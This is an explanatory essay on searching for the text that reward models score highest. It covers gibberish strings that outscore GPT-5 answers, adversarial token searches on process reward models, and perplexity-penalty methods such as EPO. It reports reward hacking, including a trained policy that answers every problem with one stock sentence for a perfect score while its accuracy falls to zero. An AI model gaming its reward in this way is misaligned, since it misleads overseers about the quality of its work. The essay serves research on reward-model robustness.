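# Fluency and naturalness constraints in the search for text that a reward model scores highest

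## What is maximal-reward text, and why constrain the search for it?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, meant to represent how much people would prefer that response. AI developers use these numbers to train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the language model towards responses that score well. Maximal-reward text is the highest-scoring response that a search finds for a given prompt. Researchers look for it because it shows fairly directly what a reward model has learned to reward, and because RLHF also pushes language models towards high-scoring text.

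The highest-scoring text is often not language at all, so researchers constrain the search to favour natural text. The constraint then helps determine which text the search selects, which raises the question of how much of any result comes from the reward model and how much from the constraint.

### Where the numbers come from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how a reward model is usually built. Developers start from a language model, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). They attach a small linear layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and training adjusts the network until the chosen responses tend to score higher than the rejected ones.

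The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of pairwise comparison. It sets the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

A reward gap of 0 means a 50% predicted chance that the first response is preferred to the second, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. The training loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). The loss is about 0.05 when the chosen response scores three points higher than the rejected one, and about 3.05 when it scores three points lower.

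This loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every response's score leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 9 on one prompt therefore doesn't mean a better response than a score of 4 on another, and zero has no special meaning. The arbitrary level of the scores also varies widely between real reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored one-token answers to a single question with ten openly available reward models. The average score was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another, though both ranked in the top twenty of the same leaderboard.

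The loss covers only the responses in the comparison data, which are mostly readable answers. This matters to anyone searching for high scores, because nothing in the loss directly lowers the score of text unlike anything the annotators saw. The score of such out-of-distribution text is an extrapolation. It might be low, as it should be, but training doesn't ensure that.

### The search problem

Stated formally, the task is to find

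argmax over y of r(x, y),

where y ranges over all token sequences, usually up to some fixed length. For a length of one, a computer can simply try everything. Llama 3, a language model family from Meta on which many reward models build, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemma 2 has about 256,000. Christian and colleagues scored every one of them. But there are 128,000^10 ten-token texts, or roughly 10^51, and a machine that scored a billion texts a second would need some 10^34 years to get through them.

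Real searches therefore cover only some of the possible texts, and the best text they find depends on the starting text, the length and the moves allowed. For example, the token-swap search that Christian and colleagues used for longer responses never adds or removes a token, so a search that starts with twenty tokens ends with twenty. The highest score found is only a lower bound on the highest score possible.

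Almost none of those 10^51 texts are language. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) searched for text that strongly activates parts of a language model. It argues that an optimizer that does not favor fluent text will return gibberish, because fluent language fills such a small region of the space of possible texts. Reward models have the same problem. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found nonsense strings that leading reward models score above reference answers from GPT-5.

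If the highest-scoring text is gibberish, it is the right result for someone testing how easily a reward model breaks, but a poor one for someone who wants to know which qualities make a readable response score higher. During RLHF, the reward model mostly scores text from a language model that starts out writing fluently, so the differences in score among fluent texts shape the chatbot first.

### How to measure naturalness

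Every constraint in this field defines natural text by the probabilities of a reference model, which is a fixed language model. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens.

Cross-entropy is the average negative log-probability per token. If a three-token text has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.02, the negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 2.30 and 3.91, and the cross-entropy is their mean, 2.30. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy, here e^2.30 = 10, so the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

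Thompson and colleagues report that twelve-token excerpts of ordinary text from the Pile, a large collection of training text, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. They treat text as within the normal range if its cross-entropy is below 6, which is about two standard deviations above the mean. The mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above it to 121. These perplexities are high for language modelling because a twelve-token excerpt gives little context for prediction.

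That threshold lets us estimate how rare natural text is. A ten-token text with a cross-entropy of 6 or less per token has a probability of at least e^(−60) under the reference model. Since probabilities sum to 1, at most e^60 such texts can exist, or about 10^26. There are 10^51 possible texts, so at most about one in 10^25 meets the threshold. Applying a threshold from one model and text length to another is imprecise, but the margin here is large enough to absorb the error.

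Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures something else: how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a distribution q of generated text and a reference distribution p,

KL(q‖p) = the average, over texts drawn from q, of log(q(y) / p(y)).

Suppose the reference model p gives each of two responses a probability of 50%, and training produces a model q that splits them 90% and 10%. The divergence KL(q‖p) is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero only when the two distributions match, and it grows without limit as q puts weight on texts that have almost no probability under p. In the special case where q always produces the same text, KL(q‖p) equals that text's total negative log-probability under p, which is its cross-entropy times its length, or 6.9 for the three-token example above.

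All of these quantities depend on the reference model. A line of computer code can be highly predictable to a model trained on a lot of code and highly unpredictable to one that wasn't, so the choice of reference model affects which texts the search can select.

### The precedent in image networks

Researchers who study image networks met the same difficulty earlier. In feature visualization, they create an image that strongly activates part of a network to see what that part responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe the basic method using GoogLeNet, an image classifier. The search starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects a chosen neuron's activation, adjusts every pixel slightly to increase that activation, and repeats.

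Optimizing an image to activate a neuron without constraints produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that the network responds to strongly but a person can make little sense of. If the optimization runs long enough, some of what the neuron detects in real photographs appears, but the patterns still dominate. Olah and colleagues do not claim to understand these patterns fully, but part of the cause seems to be the layers that shrink the image as it passes through the network, which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

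The remedy is a prior, meaning anything in the search that favours some images over others regardless of how strongly they activate the neuron. Olah and colleagues sort the priors in use into three families:

- Frequency penalties act on the noise directly, by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image at each step. They also suppress real edges, which are high-frequency features too.
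- Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. Shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 5 degrees were among the settings behind most of the article's pictures.
- Learned priors use a second network that has modelled real images. The search may run inside an image generator, so that every candidate is something the generator can draw, or it may add the image's probability to the objective.

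The families range from no constraint to searching a dataset of real photographs. Learned priors are near the photographic end and give the most realistic pictures, but the article warns that they may make it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the prior.

One of the article's examples suggests how this could go wrong. Plain optimization for one neuron produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When the researchers asked for several different images at once, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to fur texture. The dataset images that activated it included a spoon of about the right texture and colour. A strong image generator would presumably have drawn the whole dog well.

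*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) repeats the warning, naming the same ambiguity as a key drawback of generator-based methods. It instead optimizes an image so that the network's internal activations match the statistics of its activations on real photographs. This is still a prior, though a more transparent one. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying trade-off, in which optimizing only for activation makes the images drift into noise, while optimizing only for naturalness produces generic pictures unrelated to the neuron. The paper also finds that selecting real photographs from a dataset is not neutral. Keeping only those above some activation threshold tends to select photographs that barely clear it, so a small change in the threshold can change what the neuron appears to detect.

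The search procedure can also introduce a prior, and this kind is easier to miss. Olah and colleagues got much better pictures by taking gradient steps in a coordinate system based on spatial frequencies. This does not change which image is best, but they could not tell whether it only sped up the search or also steered it towards different images.

### Where text differs from images

The comparison with images only partly applies to text. A pixel can become one per cent brighter, but no text is one per cent of the way from "dog" to "cat". Language models represent tokens as continuous vectors, so a search can optimize those vectors and then replace each with the nearest real token, but Thompson and colleagues point to earlier work in which the resulting tokens activated the target only weakly. They therefore swap whole tokens in an evolutionary search for fluent text, using gradients only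 to suggest which swaps to try. Discreteness makes the search harder, though Zhou and colleagues consider it an advantage for interpretation because a token is closer to a unit of meaning than a pixel is. Blurring and small rotations also have no evident counterpart in text, so the weaker and more transparent image priors are largely unavailable.

The other difference is in the target. An image classifier and an image generator are separate networks, so it at least makes sense to ask what each contributed. A reward model is usually built from a language model, so its weights may already favor common text before anyone adds a constraint. Christian and colleagues found signs of this in reward models, which tended to give more frequent words higher scores. They suspect that this preference comes from the underlying language model. If they are right, even a search with no fluency constraint reflects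 more than human preferences, and adding a constraint strengthens a preference for common text that was partly there already.

For text, the remaining option is mostly the learned prior, the family to which the 2017 warning applies. The three common constraints all use a language model to define natural text but apply it in different places. A perplexity penalty subtracts λ times a text's cross-entropy under the reference model from its reward, where the researcher chooses λ. KL regularization, with strength β, penalises the whole distribution of generated text for moving away from the reference model. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes it as a common way to preserve fluency and limit reward hacking, which is raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Search by sampling leaves the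 reward unchanged and considers only text that a language model generates. The simplest version is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

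## What scores highest when the text need not be readable?

Without any of these constraints, the highest-scoring text that researchers have found for some leading reward models is gibberish, and it scores far higher than good answers. The clearest evidence comes from a study by Zhang and colleagues, titled *Beyond Semantic Manipulation* in an earlier version. They trained language models to raise a reward model's score after removing what usually keeps the scored text recognizable as language.

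### What the study removed

In ordinary RLHF, the language model being trained (the policy) writes a response as a sequence of tokens. Software converts those tokens to text, and the reward model's own tokenizer splits the text into tokens again, so the reward model scores the same text that the policy wrote. A KL penalty usually also keeps the policy close to its fluent starting point.

Zhang and colleagues removed both safeguards. They set the KL penalty to zero and replaced the conversion to text with a fixed remapping, so that each token the policy writes becomes some other token before scoring. They tried one remapping that passes the policy's token numbers directly to a reward model with a different vocabulary, where the same number stands for a different token, and another that shuffles the vocabulary with a fixed permutation. In both cases, a sensible paragraph from the policy reaches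 the reward model as nonsense. In an invented example, "The cat sat" might become "invoice }} nord".

The policy learns only from the scores. It writes eight responses to each prompt, and training makes those that score above their average more likely. The training prompts were 10,000 real user messages to ChatGPT, and responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. Nothing in this procedure favours readable text, but the search still has a prior, because the policy starts as an ordinary chat model and can only find strings that training reaches from there.

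Both target reward models do well on standard benchmarks. They belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3, Alibaba's language model family. Zhang and colleagues report that they rank first and sixth on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports averages of 85.8 and 79.3 across seven such benchmarks, compared with 70.5 for an older Skywork model with more than three times as many parameters. But these benchmarks mostly compare readable responses, so a high rank is little evidence of how a model scores nonsense.

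### What the search found

On 100 test prompts, the direct remapping reached a mean reward of +33.64 on the Llama-based model and the permutation reached +43.78. GPT-5's answers to the same prompts averaged +17.48, and strings of 2,048 random tokens averaged −3.42. The ordering was the same for the direct remapping on the Qwen-based model, where the optimized strings averaged +16.86, GPT-5's answers +8.12 and random tokens −7.94. On both reward models, 98% of the strings found with the direct remapping scored above the GPT-5 answer.

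The Bradley–Terry formula converts these gaps into the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A gap of 16.16 points, the smaller of the two on the Llama-based model, corresponds to odds of about ten million to one in favor of the gibberish over GPT-5's answer. On the Qwen-based model, the odds are about 6,000 to one. In reality, people would almost certainly prefer GPT-5's answer.

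The strings are repetitive. Those for the Qwen-based model mix Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of computer code. Those for the Llama-based model consist mostly of word fragments and reserved tokens, which are placeholders in the vocabulary that ordinary text doesn't contain. The remapping may partly explain the reserved tokens. The policy's vocabulary was larger than the reward model's, and the remapping changed every token number past the end of the reward model's vocabulary to the last entry. Llama 3.1 keeps its reserved tokens at the end, so thousands of the policy's tokens became the same placeholder. A true permutation never maps two tokens to the same one, so the even higher score under the permutation presumably doesn't depend on this effect.

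The policy started far below these scores. Before training, responses that had passed through the permutation averaged −18.15 on the Llama-based model, well below random tokens. With the direct remapping, the starting score was about −17. Mean reward rose slowly for about 500 training steps, then steeply, passing the GPT-5 average within 1,500 steps. Unreadable text therefore has no typical score on this reward model. Scores for such text in this one study span more than 60 points, and good answers score in the middle of that range.

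Zhang and colleagues cut strings found with the direct remapping at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each shortened version on the Llama-based model. Versions shorter than about 1,024 tokens received low or negative scores. The score was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, below the GPT-5 mean, but it was above +30 at the full 2,048. The last eighth of the string therefore accounts for most of the reward, even though it looks much like the rest.

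This rules out some simple explanations. If the reward model simply rewarded reserved tokens, the score should have risen steadily as they accumulated. If it rewarded length, the random strings, which were also 2,048 tokens long, should have scored well too. But the result doesn't show that short gibberish can't score highly. Training rewarded only the policy's finished strings, so it did not optimize the shortened versions, and a search aimed at short strings might find different ones. The highest-scoring short answers from Christian and colleagues' token-swap search were also ungrammatical.

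### Why a KL penalty on the policy would not have fixed this

It's tempting to blame the missing KL penalty for the gibberish. But in this setup, the penalty would apply to the tokens that the policy writes, before the remapping. Write o for those tokens and Φ(o) for the remapped tokens that the reward model scores. With the penalty switched on, training would maximize

the average of r(x, Φ(o)) − β · KL(q‖p),

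where q is the policy's distribution over o and p is the reference model's. The penalty keeps o close to fluent text, but fluent text after remapping is nonsense.

The permutation relabels tokens one-to-one, which leaves every probability unchanged, so the divergence between q and p equals the divergence between their remapped versions. A very large β would make the policy copy the reference model, and the reward model would receive scrambled prose of the kind that scored −18.15. With β at zero, training found strings that scored +43.78, and intermediate values trade off between these two kinds of gibberish.

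The penalty would even discourage readable text. For the reward model to receive a normal English sentence, the policy would have to write that sentence's scrambled counterpart, which would be very unlikely under the reference model. If the reference model gave each token of the counterpart a probability of one in 100,000, the cross-entropy would be 11.5 per token, compared with the average of 3.7 that Thompson and colleagues measured for short excerpts of ordinary text. A KL penalty might well have lowered the final scores, since highly repetitive strings are probably far from the reference model's usual output. But to make the scored text readable, the penalty would have to measure the tokens that the reward model receives, as it does in ordinary RLHF, where the policy's text and the scored text are the same.

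### Process reward models give a mixed result

Gibberish doesn't always score highest. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) ran a different search on process reward models, which score each step of a piece of reasoning from 0 to 1 instead of comparing whole responses. For the two Skywork models in the study, each score estimates the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last step's score is the overall score. The third model, a Qwen model, looks for the first mistake, so the lowest step score is the overall score.

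The researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and searched for one sequence of tokens that would raise their average score when added to each. The objective did not favour natural text. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions from the following year's competition.

| Process reward model | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | New problems, before → after 100 tokens |
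|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B parameters | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 | 0.305 → 0.924 |
| Skywork, 7B parameters | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.320 → 0.377 |
| Qwen, 7B parameters | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 | 0.287 → 0.245 |

The search worked extremely well on the smallest model, and the tokens it found raised scores almost as much on new problems. It achieved little on the larger Skywork model. On the Qwen model, the best result it found scored lower than adding nothing.

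Tiwari and colleagues attribute the Qwen result to the rule that the lowest-scoring step counts, because tokens that raise one step's score may lower another's. The position of the tokens probably matters too. They followed the solution for the Skywork models, but for Qwen they had to come between the question and the solution, since tokens after the first mistake would have no effect. A single token in that position cut the score from 0.658 to 0.355, so much of the loss seems to come from inserting anything at all. The study also measured how much reward surrounds a token sequence when its tokens change slightly. On Qwen, the 100 optimized tokens scored 1.57 on this measure, against 0.42 for random ones. The search apparently found better strings than chance would, but not good enough to offset the loss from inserting them. The exact figures should carry little weight, because each set had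 only eight solutions and the Qwen model's score before any attack was 0.658 on one year's solutions and 0.287 on the other's.

The tokens that worked on the small Skywork model were typically connectors and formatting marks from mathematical writing, such as "Therefore" and "Thus". Tiwari and colleagues conclude that process reward models detect fluency rather than correct reasoning. That seems slightly off for this experiment, because a hundred connectors in a row are not fluent by any perplexity measure. The model may instead respond to local signs of mathematical style, whether or not they form sentences.

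For the Qwen model, the highest-scoring text in the study is readable. In a separate experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used the process reward models to train a small language model by reinforcement learning. When trained with the Qwen model, the policy soon learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This response received the maximum score of 1.0, since a response with no mathematics contains no mistakes, and the policy's accuracy fell to zero. The token search could not have found this answer because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, not delete it.

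The policy trained against the small Skywork model instead learned to write elaborate but wrong solutions, which scored above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. On new problems, the trained policy's solutions averaged 0.641, compared with 0.246 before training. Rewording them without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. The string of connectors still scored higher on this model than the readable text that reinforcement learning found.

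### Does high-scoring gibberish count as a preference?

One way to read these results is that the gibberish is what the reward model scores highest among the texts anyone has found. It doesn't matter that people would never choose it, because an optimizer responds to the score and may end up there. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, warns that training may exploit flaws in the reward model until the policy writes nonsense. The problem predates chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to play Atari games using a fixed reward model. The agent's reward-model score kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

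On the second reading, such scores only extrapolate from readable training pairs and don't reflect a preference. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* also supports this reading, noting that machine learning models typically make meaningful predictions only on inputs like those in their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* combines the two points by describing reward hacking as a distribution shift in which optimization moves towards responses whose scores the preference data barely constrain.

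The random-token baseline raises some difficulty for each reading. If the extrapolation reading means that the reward model produces arbitrary numbers for any unfamiliar text, then some random strings should score highly. But none outscored the GPT-5 answer on the Llama-based model, and only 1% did on the Qwen-based one. The scores also cluster tightly. Among the eight random strings for a prompt on the Llama-based model, the lowest averaged −4.16 and the highest −2.33. Training on readable text evidently taught this model to give typical nonsense a low score, so it generalizes to some extent. Zhang and colleagues infer that the high scores can't be a trivial effect of unfamiliar input.

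I think a more careful version of the extrapolation reading survives this test.

The baseline measures the typical score of nonsense using some 800 random strings for each reward model, while there are about 10^10,460 possible strings of 2,048 tokens. A reward model could score nearly all of those possible strings correctly and still leave an enormous number of errors for an optimizer to find.

The first reading holds up better against the baseline, at least in its claim about the function. Particular strings score high, but strange text in general does not. On the small Skywork model, the same tokens also worked on problems the search never used, which suggests stable behaviour rather than noise. The claim that an optimizer may reach such strings is weaker. Random tokens and remapped prose both score far below good answers, so a policy that starts fluent would probably lose reward if it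 began to drift into nonsense. Zhang and colleagues' policy never had to give up a good score, because the remapping made its text nonsense from the first step.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary RLHF for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. The policy often still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Their standard objective includes a KL penalty, however, so this doesn't show what would happen without one. The recent practice of dropping the penalty doesn't settle the question either. *DAPO* (2025), a training method for long reasoning, drops it but also replaces the reward model with a rule that checks the final answer, so there is no learned score that could be wrong about gibberish.

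Language models may also be able to interpret some strings that people can't read. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) searched for noisy strings that language models could translate back into normal text. When these strings replaced the background text for a set of questions, models kept 82.0% of their original accuracy on one dataset and 61.6% on another, which tested mathematics. Similarly, a reward model could in principle process a high-scoring unreadable string much like a good answer. The length result makes this less likely for the strings that Zhang and colleagues found, since removing the last eighth of a good answer would hardly lower its score by more than 20 points. Asking language models to translate the strings into normal text would test this more directly.

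A better way to separate the two readings is to train a second reward model on the same comparisons. If human preferences determine the score of a strange response, the two models should roughly agree about it. Bukharin and colleagues did something close to this in a synthetic setting, where a stronger reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained two reward models on the same data in different orders, then trained a policy to write responses that one of them, the target model, scored high and the other scored low. On all 128 test prompts, the policy found a response that the target model scored above average and the stronger model scored far below average. Since the data were the same, the order of training must have produced much of the disagreement between the two models. This favours the extrapolation reading, although the policy was trained to find disagreement and would have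 missed any bad response that both models overrated.

Their attacks on publicly released reward models support the same conclusion. One model gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle, another to responses that repeated the prompt, and a third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all to the others. If the high scores for gibberish came from human comparisons, they should appear in more of the models.

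Bukharin and colleagues also removed these high scores by adding only about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary response as the preferred one and an attack as the rejected one, and retraining the reward model from scratch. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. The model's score on the original RewardBench, which tests judgements of readable responses, changed only from 83.29 to 83.99. The model's judgements of normal text therefore did not depend on its high scores for bad text, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that those scores were part of what it had learned about human preferences. Most of these attacks were closer to language than strings of placeholders are, and Zhang and colleagues leave adversarial training against their own attack to future work.

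## How does a perplexity penalty keep text fluent?

A perplexity penalty steers the search toward fluent text by subtracting points from any text to which a reference model gives low probability. It leaves the reward model unchanged. Retraining the reward model on its own failures can also remove high-scoring gibberish, but it changes the network that researchers want to study.

### The penalized objective

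For a prompt x and a response y of n tokens, the search looks for the text that maximizes

r(x, y) − λ · H(y), where H(y) = −(1/n) · Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Here r(x, y) is the reward, p is the reference model, and H(y) is the text's cross-entropy under that model, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. The strength λ is the number of reward points the search will give up to lower the cross-entropy by one nat. At λ = 0 the search is unconstrained. At very large λ the reward hardly matters, and the search returns the most predictable text.

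Which text wins depends on the spread of the reward scores, but not on their arbitrary level. The gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found with their direct remapping outscored GPT-5's answers by 16.16 points on one reward model and 8.74 on the other. If the gibberish had a cross-entropy of 10 and the answers had 1, the answers would win only if λ exceeded 16.16 / 9 ≈ 1.8 on the first model and 8.74 / 9 ≈ 0.97 on the second. Thompson and colleagues chose their settings for a target on about the same scale as cross-entropy, and they warn that other targets will need rescaling.

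### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

A researcher rarely knows the right λ in advance. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), the search that Thompson and colleagues introduced, handles this by optimizing for several values at once. They built it to find text that activates a chosen neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, or that makes the model predict a chosen next token. It works as follows:

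1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens. Each of the eight slots has its own λ, from 0.1 to 10, and each λ is about 1.9 times the one before.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of the penalized objective with respect to every possible token at every position. This estimates how much each swap would help without trying it.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens at each position. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token, at a random position, with a token from the shortlist.
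4. Score all 256 new texts exactly. For each λ, keep the text with the highest penalized objective. The same text may fill several slots, and forbidding this gave much worse results.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, draw a λ at random between 0.667 and 6, keep only the best text for that λ, and discard the rest.

The restarts in step 5 help the search escape local optima, where no single swap improves any text. A restart makes the population worse at first, but within ten rounds the texts are typically better than before at every level of fluency. A full run scores 76,800 candidates in about 200 seconds on one graphics card and produces a Pareto frontier, from which the researcher can then pick a text.

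Single-token swaps still have trouble with words that consist of two tokens. Replacing only one token leaves a broken word, so the search may never reach a better word that requires replacing both. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025), which presents a rival search method, describes a later version of EPO that addresses this by adding insertions, deletions and swaps drawn from the language model's predictions.

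Cardoso and colleagues also tested how well gradients identify good swaps. Helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the shortlist, but the top-ranked tokens produced a disproportionate share of the total gain. The gradients systematically underestimated some helpful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. A search that relies on gradients is therefore slightly biased against these tokens, regardless of λ.

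EPO's results also depend on chance. When Thompson and colleagues ran it 60 times on one neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Cardoso and colleagues compared EPO with six independent token-swap searches that had no fluency term, using 486 features inside another language model. The best of the six reached a higher activation than EPO on 63.2% of the features. The fluency term presumably explains part of that gap, but Cardoso and colleagues attribute it mainly to EPO's shared population, which tends to fill with minor variations of one text.

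### Applying the search to a reward model

EPO requires only that gradients can flow from the target back to the tokens, so the target can be a reward model's score instead of a neuron's activation. But the reward and the cross-entropy must use the same tokens, so the reference model has to share the reward model's tokenizer. For a reward model built on Llama 3, the obvious choice is another Llama 3 model. But that model may be the one from which the reward model's training started, and the two may give high scores to the same kinds of text.

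The search also has to hold the user's prompt fixed and swap only tokens in the response, whereas Thompson and colleagues optimized the whole input. Length is a bigger practical problem, because 300 rounds of single swaps allow an average of 25 changes per position in a 12-token text but only 1.5 in a 200-token answer. Much of a long answer's starting text could therefore survive and act as an additional prior.

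### How λ picks the text: the frontier for "dog"

In one experiment, Thompson and colleagues searched for texts after which Pythia-12B would predict the token "dog". The target was the logit difference, the model's raw score for "dog" minus its raw score for the most likely alternative. When this difference is above zero, "dog" is the most likely next token. They rejected any text that contained the letters "dog", because otherwise the search often just repeated the word.

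The table gives the published frontier. Its last two columns follow from the published figures, and the final column gives the λ values at which each of the seven texts has the highest penalized objective.

| Text | Logit difference | Perplexity | Cross-entropy | Wins for λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a` | −1.58 | 72 | 4.28 | above 10.9 |
| `animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your` | 0.97 | 91 | 4.51 | 5.1 to 10.9 |
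| `animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your` | 1.13 | 94 | 4.54 | 2.7 to 5.1 |
| `canine not running is shown by 1. >The` | 3.24 | 208 | 5.34 | 0.71 to 2.7 |
| `canine not running and shown by 1. >The` | 3.59 | 341 | 5.83 | 0.33 to 0.71 |
| `canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The` | 4.57 | 6,718 | 8.81 | 0.05 to 0.33 |
| `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` | 4.62 | 18,840 | 9.84 | below 0.05 |

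At λ = 1, for example, the fourth text scores 3.24 − 5.34 = −2.10, ahead of the fifth at −2.24 and the third at −3.41. The second text scores highest at λ = 10, and the sixth scores highest at λ = 0.1.

At λ = 5, the text is about animals that rile "your" something, and a researcher who saw only this text might conclude that the model predicts "dog" in sentences about pets. At λ = 1, the text starts with "canine" and ends with "The", and the same researcher might conclude that the prediction depends on a synonym. The text changes abruptly and completely at a λ of about 2.7, though nothing about the target changes there.

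The trade-off between fluency and logit difference also varies widely along the frontier. Moving from the first text to the fourth raises the logit difference by 4.82 and worsens fluency by about one nat. Moving from the fourth to the last raises the logit difference by only another 1.38 and worsens fluency by 4.5 nats. "Canine" and "The" remain throughout that stretch, so most of the gibberish contributes little. A researcher needs the whole frontier, not just the highest-scoring text, to see this.

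The same λ can also produce quite different levels of fluency for different targets. At λ = 0.35, the winning text for "dog" has a perplexity of 341, while the winning text for the token "AI" has a perplexity of 1,858 on the frontier that Thompson and colleagues published. With reward models, fluency at a given λ will probably vary similarly from one prompt to the next, so a fixed λ is a poor way to hold naturalness constant.

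### Mean or total log-probability

Dividing the penalty by the number of tokens can reverse the ranking of two texts. A text of 10 tokens at 8 nats each totals 80 nats, while one of 200 tokens at 2 nats each totals 400. A penalty on the total therefore favours the short, strange text, while a penalty on the mean favours the long, fluent one. In the original EPO, every text has 12 tokens, so switching between the two penalties only rescales λ. The choice matters once a search can insert tokens or compare answers of different lengths. KL regularization, for instance, implies a penalty on the total.

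A penalty on a text's total negative log-probability favours short texts and, in the extreme, empty ones. Suppose the reference model gives the empty response a probability of 1 in 10,000. Its total is then 9.2 nats, less than the 10 nats for 20 very predictable tokens at 0.5 nats each. In translation experiments from 2019 that Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) cite in *Locally Typical Sampling*, the most probable output was usually the empty string. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) reports the same for a model that completes short stories. In the LLaMA family, the most probable output was more often empty when the request was more open-ended.

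A penalty on the mean has a different weakness, because a long fluent text can hide a few very strange tokens. In a text that otherwise averages 2 nats per token, replacing one ordinary token with a 14-nat token raises the mean by 1 if the text has 12 tokens, but by only 0.06 if it has 200. At λ = 1, the strange token would improve the longer text's total score if it added more than 0.06 points of reward. Bukharin and colleagues found a reward model that gave high scores to long responses with gibberish in the middle, and a mean penalty would barely lower the scores of such responses. Meister and colleagues point to linguistic research suggesting that, for human readers, very predictable words in one half of a sentence don't make up for a syntax error in the other.

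### A linear penalty or a threshold

A linear penalty never stops rewarding predictability. Text that is already as predictable as ordinary prose can still gain points by becoming more so. Cardoso and colleagues instead let the user set a threshold τ and penalize only the excess:

r(x, y) − λ · max(0, H(y) − τ).

On the "dog" frontier, a linear penalty with λ = 3 selects the third text, about animals that rile. With the same λ and a threshold of 6, the limit that Thompson and colleagues treat as normal for 12-token texts, the first five texts incur no penalty, and the fifth wins with a logit difference of 3.59. The threshold also makes the result less sensitive to λ, since the fifth text wins for every λ above about 0.35. But the researcher now has to choose τ, and the winner will usually be just under that limit, so it will tend to be as strange as the limit allows.

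Cardoso and colleagues also raise λ gradually along an S-shaped curve, so that the search can pursue high activations almost freely in the early rounds. Constant penalties had worked badly in a separate test on 50 features, most of them hard. Of the four strengths tried, from 0.3 to 9, the stronger ones lowered the activations that the search reached across the whole set. This counts against the idea that a fluency term helps the search by steering it away from bad local optima, though it may still help the person who reads the result.

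### Which model judges fluency, and in what context

No single perplexity threshold suits all human writing. Three studies measured the average perplexity of human text with versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, and got very different results. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) reports 12.38 for web pages, *Voice Under Revision* (2026) reports 22.8 for personal narratives, and *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports 40.0 for 200 samples from the M4 dataset. The kind of text, its length and the size of the model could all contribute to these differences. A threshold that suits one of these settings would therefore be too strict or too loose in another.

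Thompson and colleagues mostly used Pythia-12B both as the network under study and as the judge of fluency. They note that larger judges need more compute but lead to texts that people understand more easily. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, give a reason to use a separate model as the judge. They studied ways of altering a language model's behaviour and measured perplexity with an outside model because the alterations might have distorted the altered model's own probabilities. A similar concern applies to a reward model, which is made by altering a language model through training. An outside judge has to follow the shared-tokenizer rule only if the search uses its gradients. In principle, a search could take gradients from the reward model alone and use any language model to score the finished texts at the selection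 step.

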